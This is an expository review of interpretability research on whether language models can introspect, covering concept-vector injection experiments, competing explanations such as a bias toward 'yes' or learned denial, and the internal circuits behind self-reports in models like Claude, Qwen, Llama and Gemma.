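Models never encounter injections in training or ordinary use, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how the results apply to more natural conditions. The remaining experiment avoids this problem by measuring activations during ordinary generation without altering them. It tests whether a model can control an internal state rather than report one.

The prompt tells the model to write a particular sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as it writes. A second version tells it not to think about the word. The model writes the same sentence in both cases, so differences in its activations can't come from differences in its text. At each token of the sentence, Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activation h and the concept vector v for aquariums:

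cos(h, v) = (h·v) / (|h| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. With the vector (3, −1) from the made-up probing example, an activation of (4, 1) scores 0.84 and one of (1, 2) scores 0.14. As a baseline, Lindsey used the similarity to vectors for unrelated words.

In every model, the average similarity was above the baseline when the model was told to think about the word. It was lower when the model was told not to, but in most models it was still above the baseline. The similarity was uneven across tokens, with spikes that followed no obvious pattern.

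Older models typically showed a larger difference between the two instructions here, and the most capable models did not stand out. The signal also faded earlier in the newer models. In Opus 4.1, it was back to the baseline by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the next word. The signal was still present at the last layer in the Claude 3 models, and Lindsey compares this to an impulse to say the word.

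Some trace of "aquariums" is expected, because attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. The difference between the instructions is more interesting. It also appeared when the prompt, instead of giving an order, promised a reward for thinking about the word. It was much weaker or absent when the prompt only made a statement such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". The models therefore respond to what they are told to do and not just to the word "don't". Lindsey suspects that they use the same mechanism when a user asks them to write about a topic, and notes that this mechanism may not require introspection.

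*Verbalizable Representations* repeated the experiment with the Jacobian lens, which shows words as well as similarities. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon" in the middle layers, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appears in the expression, so the model was doing more than carrying words forward from the prompt.

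Across many trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared often when the model was told to think about it, and this tended to happen more in larger models. When the model was told to ignore the concept, it appeared less often, but still more than with no instruction. The researchers compare this to people who can't help thinking of a white bear after being told not to. But mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so a high reading alone isn't evidence of control.

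The lens also showed words for the mental task itself, such as "thinking" and "imagery". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that "damn" and "failure" frequently appeared when a forbidden concept appeared anyway, as though Claude recognized its own lapse. If it did, this would be a second-order representation that arose without any injection. But the prompt describes a mental task, and a model trained on many stories about people failing at such tasks might associate them with these words whether or not it detects its own failure. A better test would compare trials with the same instruction to see whether "failure" appears only when the forbidden concept does. Researchers could then remove the concept from the activations and check whether "failure" disappears too, and whether the model, when asked, says that it kept the word out of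 its mind.

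## Other explanations for noticing a planted change

Opus 4.1 reported about one planted concept in five and made no false reports, but Lindsey's results don't show what produced the "yes" answers. Adding a vector to the activations disturbs a model in several ways at once. It may push any answer toward "yes", make the model less sure of everything, or just make the situation seem odd. Training also affects the answers, because many assistants have learned to deny having thoughts. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly on open models, since outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude.

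### A push toward "yes"

An injected vector might raise the score of "yes" whatever the question is. Lindsey's unrelated control questions got no more "yes" answers with an injection, but a count of answers can miss a push. If a model chooses only between "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" depends on d, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no":

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose d is −6 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for a control question about breathing underwater, and an injection adds 5 to both.

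| Question | d before | "Yes" before | d after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −6 | 0.25% | −1 | 27% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −12 | 0.0006% | −7 | 0.09% |

In 100 trials without an injection, this made-up model would probably never answer "yes". With an injection, it would answer "yes" about a quarter of the time when asked whether it detects a thought, and still almost never when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. These results look much like Lindsey's, even though the injection shifted d by the same amount for both questions, so comparing the shifts in d is a safer test.

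In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept vector at the tokens of one short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, d was −3.96. The strongest injection in the lowest layer raised it by 3.19, and detection accuracy, adjusted for the model's initial preference for "no", was 97.3 percent. But the same injection raised d by 3.22 on factual questions with the answer "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts in d on the detection question and the factual questions had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

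The 97.3 percent also depends heavily on the adjustment. A rise of 3.19 leaves d at −0.77, or a 32 percent probability of "yes", so the model was still more likely to answer "no". Opus 4.1 said "yes" in some trials, and an explanation of the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B may not apply to it.

A general push toward "yes" also doesn't explain the results for two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald gave both models Lindsey's prompt and injected 821 concepts. Using the logit lens, they found that injection made "yes" more likely relative to "no" on the question about injected thoughts, even when the model went on to answer "no". In the middle layers, the increase was often by a factor of 10 to 1,000. On ordinary factual questions with the answer "no", injection made "yes" substantially less likely.

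Lederman and Mahowald did find a narrower bias in Qwen, which also tended to say "yes" to other strange questions with a similar setup. In one condition, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as injections into itself. They therefore focused on the layers and strengths where this happened least, and there Qwen said "yes" more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of the control questions. That is evidence of something beyond the bias, though choosing the conditions this way probably makes the difference look larger than it is.

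### Less certainty about everything

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Introspection or entropy?*, suggests that injection makes a model less certain rather than more agreeable. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. If injection raises entropy, d should move toward zero whether it starts out positive or negative.

Suppose an injection halves every d. A question that starts at −12 moves to −6, and one that starts at −6 moves to −3, so both shift toward "yes", but by different amounts. A question whose answer is obviously "yes" and that starts at 12 moves to 6, a shift toward "no". A general push toward "yes" would have raised its d above 12.

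The post tests this on 14 open models from five families. Its introspection score is the shift on the question about injected thoughts minus the shift on factual questions. The average score was 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16, but it reveals little about whether any particular model can introspect because scores varied widely. Qwen 1.7B scored 4.14 and Llama 3B scored 3.27, while Qwen 32B scored −2.83. Individual scores are also hard to interpret, because halving every d produces a positive score if the model initially favors "no" more strongly on the question about thoughts than on the factual questions, and a negative score if the reverse is true.

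To separate lower certainty from a push toward "yes", the author reversed the questions, for example by asking whether the Earth is round instead of flat. On these, several models moved toward "no", as the entropy account predicts. Others didn't, and Gemma 1B moved toward "yes" on both kinds of question. The loss of certainty was clearer in individual questions, where a strong initial preference for either answer usually weakened.

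But lower certainty alone can't make "yes" the more likely answer. If a negative d only moves toward zero, the probability of "yes" stays below 50 percent. Gemma 3 27B detected some concepts in at least 90 percent of trials, so something else must contribute to those detections.

The post also tested whether the models' answers depended on which concept was injected. The prompt asked about a thought of "oceans", for example, while the injected vector was for either "oceans" or a distant concept such as "masquerades". No model moved significantly further toward "yes" when the concepts matched, so the answers depended on whether a vector was injected, not on its concept. When a model then names the right concept, the post attributes this to the vector, which is still active and makes the model more likely to say the word.

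In a comment under the post, a *Latent Introspection* researcher objected that leaving the vector active while the model answers adds noise and makes it impossible to tell whether the model identified the concept or was steered toward it. In that paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues remove the vector before they ask the question, and their model can still pick the injected concept from a list of nine. The vector can't have pushed the model toward that word directly, because it is no longer active. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that its effects can persist in the stored activations without the model recognizing them. The model may pick "oceans" because the earlier activations make that word more likely, much as a conversation about ships would.

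### Finding the altered sentence

A uniform shift in a model's yes-or-no answers can't help it identify which part of a text researchers have altered. Hahami and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 8B ten short sentences and injected a concept at only one of them. They began the model's answer with a claim of detection and let the model supply the sentence number. They also repeated each trial with the injection at each sentence in turn, so a preference for one number could not improve the model's overall accuracy.

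With the injection in layer 2, the model picked the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Its best accuracy was 76 percent at layer 3 and 65 percent at layer 4, and accuracy fell to about chance beyond layer 8. In another task, two sentences received the same concept at different strengths, and the model had to pick the stronger injection. At layer 3, with strengths of 3 and 7, it was right 83 percent of the time. The closer pair of 3 and 5 was harder.

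To find out why only early injections work, the researchers followed the signal through the network in a version of the test with five sentences. One layer after the injection, the altered sentence gained the most attention in all 32 attention heads. The disturbance faded from layer to layer, and the model needed many more layers to turn the signal into an answer. The logit lens favored the right number in 28 percent of cases at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. A late injection therefore leaves too few layers to produce the right number.

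These results show that Llama's answer can depend on where and how strongly its activations were altered, but they are weaker evidence that it is reporting on itself. In the lowest layers, activations are still close to the input embeddings, so an injection there may resemble a strange word, which the model would also notice. Hahami and colleagues think the model handles injections with the same general mechanisms it uses for ordinary text.

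One could test this by asking the model to pick any sentence it likes. If it picked the altered sentence just as often, the injection would only have made that sentence stand out. This explanation fits Lindsey's experiment less well, because Opus 4.1 detected thoughts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through the network.

### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

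Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can detect an injection without having access to its content. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3 235B claimed to detect a thought in 53.9 percent of trials with usable answers. It named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7 percent for detection and 12.9 percent for naming the concept. Neither model gave a false positive, though there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

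When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. This suggests that the models fall back on a typical word when they have to name something. Qwen also says "apple" with a probability of 97 percent when the prompt is just "Name a word", but Llama almost never does, so a general habit of saying "apple" can't fully explain the guesses.

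A model that identified the concept in some trials could make the same kind of wrong guesses in the others, so the wrong guesses alone don't show that models never have access to the concept. Lederman and Mahowald therefore examined the trials in which models got the concept right.

In one test, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its answer. Qwen claimed to detect a thought almost as often as when the injection continued, but for injections in the later half of the network, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. Qwen typically said "apple" or another wrong word after about 12 words, but with an injection at layer 35, it took about 43 words to reach the right one. Both results suggest that the correct name often comes from continued steering during the answer rather than from the original detection.

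Another experiment replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread". This clue improved identification more than detection. At one layer, Qwen's identification rate rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points. The clue produced no false positives, so the models did not simply treat the odd word as evidence of a planted thought.

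Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people can notice that something unusual has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation. A signal that something is unusual can be useful without identifying the cause, but like the threshold rule discussed earlier, it doesn't have to represent anything about the model's own processing.

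The earlier controls with random vectors suggest that detection depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. But a detector might respond more strongly to some directions than others without giving the model access to what those directions represent.

### Strange activations or a strange prompt

A model that can notice only that something is odd may respond the same way whether the oddness is in its activations or in the text. In Lindsey's main experiment, the statements "researchers altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials that separate the two, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

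| Trial | Text | Activations | Correct answer with two options | Correct answer with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Usual prompt | Nothing added | No injection | No intervention |
| Injected | Usual prompt | Concept vector added | Injection | Activations altered |
| Prompt-manipulated | "You are obsessed with" a concept, then the usual prompt | Nothing added | No injection | Text manipulated |

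Singh and colleagues describe four open models as frequently mistaking prompt-manipulated trials for injections, but their results differ by model. With two options, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result, detecting some injections with very few false positives in normal trials, but both also labeled prompt-manipulated trials as injections. With three options, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen3 strongly preferred to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed with three options. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention, so its results provide little evidence about this mistake.

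The mistake is more understandable when there are only two options, because a prompt that makes a model think constantly about bread could reasonably count as putting a thought into its mind. That justification no longer holds when there is a third option, that someone manipulated the text. The models fail even though they could find the answer by reading the prompt.

Their failure may therefore reflect difficulty with the task as well as a lack of introspection. Singh and colleagues say that some models tend to give the same answer regardless of the trial. They also grant that a model that does monitor its internal states could represent a thought without representing where it came from. People can likewise have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it recently.

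The result still weakens the original inference. Judged by the two-option test, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially better at introspection than the Claude models Lindsey studied, yet it can't distinguish an altered activation from an explicit instruction. Its "yes" answers show that it responds to something unusual, but not that it recognizes an internal change. Claude might pass the three-way test, but Singh and colleagues could not run it on the models Lindsey used.

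### Learned denial

A model might notice an injection and still answer "no" because training has taught it to deny having mental states. Suppose it detects 60 percent of injections but answers "no" for two thirds of those. It would report only 20 percent of all injections, and it would have detected half of the ones it failed to report.

Learned denial can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A model that starts with a strong preference for "no" will rarely give a false positive, even if its occasional "yes" comes from a general push toward that answer. In the made-up logit example, normal trials produce no false positives because d starts low. To interpret a zero false-positive rate, researchers therefore need a comparison with equally unlikely answers to other questions.

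Some studies find signs that a model detected an injection even though it answered "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost always denied an injection when simply asked about it. The logit lens still showed a clear signal of detection inside the network, which weakened in the final layers. In the larger models that Lederman and Mahowald tested, the final layers also reduced the advantage that "yes" had gained in the middle layers.

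Pearson-Vogel and colleagues strengthened the signal by giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, their post about the work, adds that the document didn't have to be accurate, since vague and poetic texts about resonance and echoes produced similar shifts. The texts therefore probably don't work by teaching the model how to inspect itself. They may make it more willing to talk as though it had thoughts, or make its answer depend more on information it already had.

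With the text, the injection made a larger difference to the logits. A general bias toward "yes" can't explain this, because it would raise "yes" equally with and without an injection. But the model could still be following the text's suggestion that echoes and disturbances count as signs of introspection.

In December 2026, Shiller repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and examined how correct answers relate to denials of having mental states. He also tested how much other explanations could account for without introspection. He concluded that complicating factors "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection". This conclusion depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. Shiller assumes that we should not expect current training to produce introspection, so other explanations that account for much of the evidence count heavily against it. He considers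 the question open, and he could not test the strongest closed models.

### Information that never reaches the answer

Denial is only one reason a model might fail to report a change that is detectable in its activations. Ferrara looked for such failures in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In each experiment, he gave the models ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of their computation (the residual stream, an attention head, or a feature found by an interpretability method), and asked them whether anything had changed.

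Ferrara compared the answers with three controls:

- **Sham runs.** The researcher asks the same questions without changing anything, so a model that always says "yes" gets no credit.
- **Matched random changes.** A random change disrupts the model's output about as much as the targeted one. Matching only the length of the vectors is less strict, because two vectors of the same length can do very different amounts of damage.
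- **A text-only observer.** A copy of the model receives only the visible output and tries to infer whether anything changed. The altered model has to do better than this copy to show access to something an outside reader lacks.

He applied some controls less well than others. The random changes were as disruptive as the targeted ones in only one model, and he used the weakest kind of observer he had designed. These shortcomings matter less because the models did not seem to detect the changes. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the AUROC of their answers was 0.5007, which is precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than 0.0015 over chance.

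The information was nevertheless present, since a linear probe distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. In layers after the intervention, including the last one before the answer, probes made no errors on new examples. This is not very surprising, because an added vector leaves a systematic difference that a probe can be trained to detect. The model, by contrast, has to connect that difference to a question in English without having seen labeled examples.

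Training can teach a model to report planted changes. After fine-tuning on this task, one model correctly classified 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs, even though the vectors were not in its training data. The test can therefore detect successful reports. The result also weakens the explanation that other models fail because their activations lack the necessary information.

Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, but it reported lower confidence in that answer after an intervention. Its reported confidence distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Confidence might have fallen because the model monitors its processing, but the intervention might also have made all its answers less certain, as the entropy account predicts. Asking the model for its confidence on unrelated questions would help to separate these explanations.

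Ferrara's null result doesn't contradict the positive results, which came from models many times larger. His models also had to detect a change while handling a benchmark question, and many of the changes were not concept vectors.

### What the simpler explanations leave unexplained

| Explanation | What it can explain | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| A general push toward "yes" | Shifts on yes-or-no questions in Llama 3.1 8B | The same model finding the altered sentence, or the opposite shift on factual questions in larger models |
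| Less certainty | Many answers moving toward an even choice | A reliable "yes" where the model first preferred "no" |
| Continued steering | Correct names while the vector is active | Picking the right concept after researchers remove the vector |
| A response to anything odd | Detection with wrong names, and confusion between prompts and injections | How the model locates an injection or picks its concept from a list |
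| Learned denial | Weak reports despite an internal signal, and few false positives | Where the signal behind the denial comes from |

Different explanations may be right for different models, and several can apply to the same model. But a combination of them could explain almost any pattern of answers, so each needs to predict a result that the others don't. For example, the shift in answers to "Is the Earth round?" can distinguish a push toward "yes" from lower certainty.

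In open models, some information about a planted change can reach the answer without passing through the text. The models can sometimes use it to find the altered sentence or recover the concept. None of these results requires the model to represent the change as something that happened to its own processing. For Claude, Lindsey's control questions make a broad tendency to say "yes" a less likely explanation, but Lindsey compared only answers, not logits. Anthropic could compare the logit shifts and run the three-way test with manipulated prompts on the same models.

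## How a planted change becomes a spoken report

A model's answers don't show how an injected vector leads it to say "yes". The cause might be a detector, a weakened tendency to say "no", or something closer to self-monitoring. Several groups have therefore looked for the components inside the network that respond to the vector, then altered them to see whether the report changes.

### A signal that fades before the answer

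Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They injected the concept vector into layers 21 to 42 during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. They read the probability of "yes" directly from the logits, so they could measure effects far too small to notice in sampled answers.

When the prompt gave a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, so the model's output showed almost no sign of detection. The logit lens, however, showed the probability of "yes" starting to rise around layer 48, several layers after the last injection, and approaching 100 percent between layers 58 and 62. Most of this increase disappeared in the last two or three layers.

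The researchers offer three possible reasons for the drop. Training may have taught the model to deny such things, text in which an AI reports an injected thought may be rare, or the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. They tested none of these. A "yes" on the logit lens at layer 60 may not be an answer the model had reached and then withheld.

They then added the document in favor of AI introspection, which explains how stored activations carry information to later tokens and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 percent. Without an injection, it rose by only 0.6 points, to 0.8 percent.

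The results for other prompts again suggest that the document did not work by teaching the model where to look. In one prompt, the researchers falsely said they had retrained the model's weights. With the same document, the model's accuracy (the average of its rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers) was 84 percent under this false description and 70 percent under the true one. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was highest with a page of meaningless filler text, also at 84 percent.

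In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, largely because the model now output "yes" in 97 percent of runs without an injection. These figures imply that it output "yes" less often with an injection, in about 73 percent of runs. A prompt's effect on one model therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

Random vectors of the same length moved Qwen's answer about the injection by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. But concept vectors also moved answers to questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, these answers moved more than the answer about the injection did.

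### How much the activations reveal about the concept

A "yes" does not show that the model has any information about which concept it received. To measure this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and read the probability of each number. They summarized the results as mutual information, the measure that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used for planning. Here it can be written as

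I = H(predicted) − H(predicted | injected)

where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. The first term measures how much the predictions vary over all trials, and the second how much they still vary once the injected concept is fixed. If every concept always led to its own number, I would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

Mutual information, I, measures how well the predictions distinguish the injected concepts, not how often they are right. In a made-up case with only two concepts, cats and bread, suppose the model picks the right one 75 percent of the time. The predictions then have 1 bit of entropy overall and 0.81 bits for each injected concept, so I is 0.19 bits. If the model always picks bread for cats and cats for bread, I is 1 bit, although every answer is wrong.

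For Qwen, it was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The larger figure is about as much information as a hint that narrows nine equally likely concepts to between four and five. The highest value under any of the 24 prompts was 1.66 bits.

The information varied widely between concepts. With the document, the model gave the right number 99.7 percent of the probability for programming and 95.6 percent for truth, but 38.9 percent for love and less than 1 percent for cats and bread. The average over all nine concepts was about 30 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Programming and truth were also the model's usual wrong answers, and together received three quarters of the probability across all trials.

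These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62, and they drop in the last two layers. They measure what researchers could read shortly before the output, which is more than the model would have said. Random noise could not produce them, but lingering traces of the injected concept could, as Lederman and Mahowald objected. The yes-or-no answers were at chance under the prompt with the most information about the concept. Naming a concept and detecting an injection may therefore depend on different parts of the network.

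### Features that hold the default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces both abilities through Gemma 3 27B. The researchers made most of their injections at layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, which are trained substitutes for the model's feed-forward networks, to break the networks' activity into features, and examined those features at the last token of the prompt.

Some of the features, which the researchers call gates, make the answer "no" more likely. Many of them normally respond to text in which someone gives a negative answer to a question. The gates are most active when there is no injection. The strongest gate, in layer 45, becomes less active whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it.

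Other features, the evidence carriers, mostly sit in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in a particular direction, and tends to suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some match the concept, so that injecting "granite" activates features for geological terms. Others respond to interjections and abrupt turns in informal writing. The proposed chain of events is

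concept vector → more active evidence carriers → less active gates → weaker support for "no"

To test the links, the researchers restored features in injected runs to their values from normal runs (those without an injection), or copied values from injected runs into normal ones. Restoring a gate turns it back on, because gates are active by default.

| Intervention | Result | What it establishes |
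|---|---|---|
| Restore the gates in injected runs | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Most detections require quiet gates |
| Copy the gates' injected values into normal runs | The model claims a thought in up to 25.1% of trials | Quiet gates can produce a claim without an injection, but less often than an injection does |
| Restore the gates after writing a claim of detection for the model | Correct naming falls from 57.7% to 46.2% | Naming mostly bypasses the gates |
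| Restore the evidence carriers | The strongest gate becomes about twice as active | The carriers suppress this gate |
| Restore the features that most favor "yes" | Detection hardly changes | Detection does not work by activating these features |
| Restore the feed-forward network in layer 45 | Detection falls from 39.0% to 24.2% | This layer does more of the work than any other single layer |

Researchers made the model falsely report a thought in normal runs, where nothing had been injected, by turning down the features that usually make it say "no". The report therefore follows these gate features, even when they don't correctly indicate whether a thought was injected.

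The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Restoring the highest-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly, perhaps because so many others remained. The strongest gate doesn't determine the answer alone, since its activity correlates only weakly with detection (−0.23).

Weakening "no" makes "yes" more likely, just as strengthening "yes" would, so the circuit doesn't rule out every explanation based on a shift between the two answers. It does count against the simplest one, in which some concept vectors happen to point partly along a single "yes" direction. If this alone explained detection, the model could not detect both the difference A − B and its opposite, B − A. Gemma detected both differences 23.3 percent of the time for pairs of concepts it usually detected, and 3.2 percent of the time for pairs it usually missed.

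Measuring the gates while Gemma answers questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater would also help. If the injection reduces their activity there too, it weakens "no" in general, and the model's factual knowledge keeps the answer correct. If it does not, the gates are more specific to questions about the model's own state.

Detecting the change and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms. Detection was best when the researchers injected the concept vector in the middle layers. When they prewrote a claim of detection for the model, its naming improved as the injection moved toward the late layers. A vector injected near the output passes through few remaining layers before it makes the matching word more likely.

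The researchers also raised the detection rate without giving the model more information about the injection. At half the usual strength, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. They then trained a single vector to improve the reports and added it in every trial. On new concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false positives. Because the vector was the same in every trial, it carried no information about whether a concept was present, so the relevant signal must already have been in the model. The researchers think the trained vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports.

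### Attention heads that find the altered token

The gates in Gemma 3 27B help explain whether a model reports a change, but not how it could locate the change. Zou and colleagues studied both questions with the task described earlier, in which a model must identify which of ten tokens received a concept vector, or answer "none". They scored only the logits for the first token of the answer, so the model could not use anything it had already written, and no second model had to grade the answer.

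In Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, middle-layer activations differed depending on whether the model would name a position or say "none". Information about the position itself rose sharply at one later layer.

The researchers then searched for attention heads that control the two parts of the answer. In each model, they selected 32 heads, about 3 to 4 percent of the total, that affect whether the model names a position at all. Copying these heads' outputs from an injected run into a normal one produced more reports of a change, and restoring the normal outputs of a separately selected set of 32 heads suppressed reports. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads, but they work differently from the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, which promote a "no" answer until they are suppressed. The heads instead carry a signal that something has changed.

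One or two attention heads in a later layer, called router heads, help select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector injected at one position (say, 3) and the router heads' outputs from a run with it injected at another (say, 7), and put both into a run with no injection. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3 to 5 percent. Most of the remaining answers were "none" in Qwen and Gemma, while Llama often named some other position.

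In injected runs, restoring the gate heads to normal made the model answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still supplied a position. Zou and colleagues see this as evidence that the model does not translate the vector directly into an answer. The result shows that a separate step affects whether the model reports the position, but that step could be a fixed rule for comparing signals.

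Their controls answer one objection to earlier localization experiments, that an injection may just look like a strange word. When they wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting its vector, the models were poor at picking out its position. The size of the change also explains little of why a model located some concepts better than others. The concepts it located well changed the keys and values that the gate heads read by up to 1.2 times as much as those it located poorly. Their changes also lined up better with what the heads were reading, by a factor of up to 3.9. This makes the heads more like a filter for certain directions than the threshold on vector length that Singh and colleagues imagined.

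The circuit did not always produce the correct answer when no change had been planted. Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of these normal runs when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, compared with 97 percent when they were letters in alphabetical order. The researchers built their tests from the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the reported accuracies don't apply to concepts in general.

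*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no attention head that mattered much on its own. That doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because its researchers examined heads and attention layers one at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues chose 32 heads for their combined effect. The tasks also place different demands on attention. In Gemma 3 27B, the injection apparently reached the token where the answer begins, so the later layers could work on it there. In the localization task, attention had to carry the signal from an earlier token. Nobody has yet shown that the same components serve both tasks.

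### A common cause for a choice and its description

Injected vectors are foreign to the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* studies reports about something that a model has learned, with no injection. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences over five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The correct choice was always the option with the higher utility:

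U(x) = Σ_i p_i · x_i

where x_i is the value of attribute i, scaled to its range, and p_i is the character's hidden weight for it. The training data contained choices but never stated the weights.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They compared these numbers with the weights that best explained the model's choices. After 1,000 training steps, the choices matched the hidden weights with a correlation of 0.82, but the self-reports matched the choices with a correlation of only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

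This gave the researchers two versions of the model that chose similarly well and differed mainly in how accurately they described their choices. They then trained small add-ons, called adapters, on top of each version, each for one new character. They kept 32 matched pairs and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting.

| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
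|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the parts used for choosing and for reporting | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Most important layer for choosing | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reporting | 38 | 38 |

The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference accurately only if the preference appears early enough in the network for existing machinery to put it into words. The inaccurate reporters fit this explanation, because information from layer 49 can't reach layer 38 within the same pass. To test this further, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller Qwen model. Its reports were much more accurate than when they trained the later layers too.

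Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also switched on just the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the choice and the report have a common cause. Zou and colleagues instead make a causal claim about how a planted change leads to a report. Their task doesn't test whether the change also affects the model's other behavior.

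A model's choice and its report can share a cause without the model monitoring itself. For example, a prompt might tell the model to imagine that it is Prometheus and ask which hotel it would prefer. The model could store the fact that Prometheus likes quiet hotels and use it both to choose a hotel and to report the weights. The report would be accurate and grounded, but it would depend on that fact rather than on a record of how the model made its choice. Asking for one character's preferences while the model chooses as another would help to distinguish this from self-monitoring.

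### Which contents a model can put into words

To name a concept, a model must also represent it in a form that can influence its words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the set of such representations the J-space, after the Jacobian lens used to find it. At each point, the J-space consists of a few lens directions. The researchers compare it to a workspace that many parts of the network can read from.

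In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated such swaps across 14 categories, such as countries and animals. Swapping lens directions brought the new word into the model's top five candidates in 88 percent of trials. They also split concept vectors into two parts. Swapping the part inside the J-space had the same effect in 59 percent of trials, and swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 percent.

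Information can guide the model's writing without entering the J-space. In one example, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked the model to predict the word, it suggested "unacceptable", but the lens never showed "adjective". When they asked for the word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared on the lens while the model was reading the same passage, so the question changed which facts about the text were available to report.

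The internal state behind a model's report can differ from the one that controls its writing. In a summary of the research, Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude's answer was grounded in Lindsey's sense because it depended on an internal state, but a different state determined the language it wrote in. Other self-reports could be wrong for the same reason, even if the model can accurately put its internal states into words.

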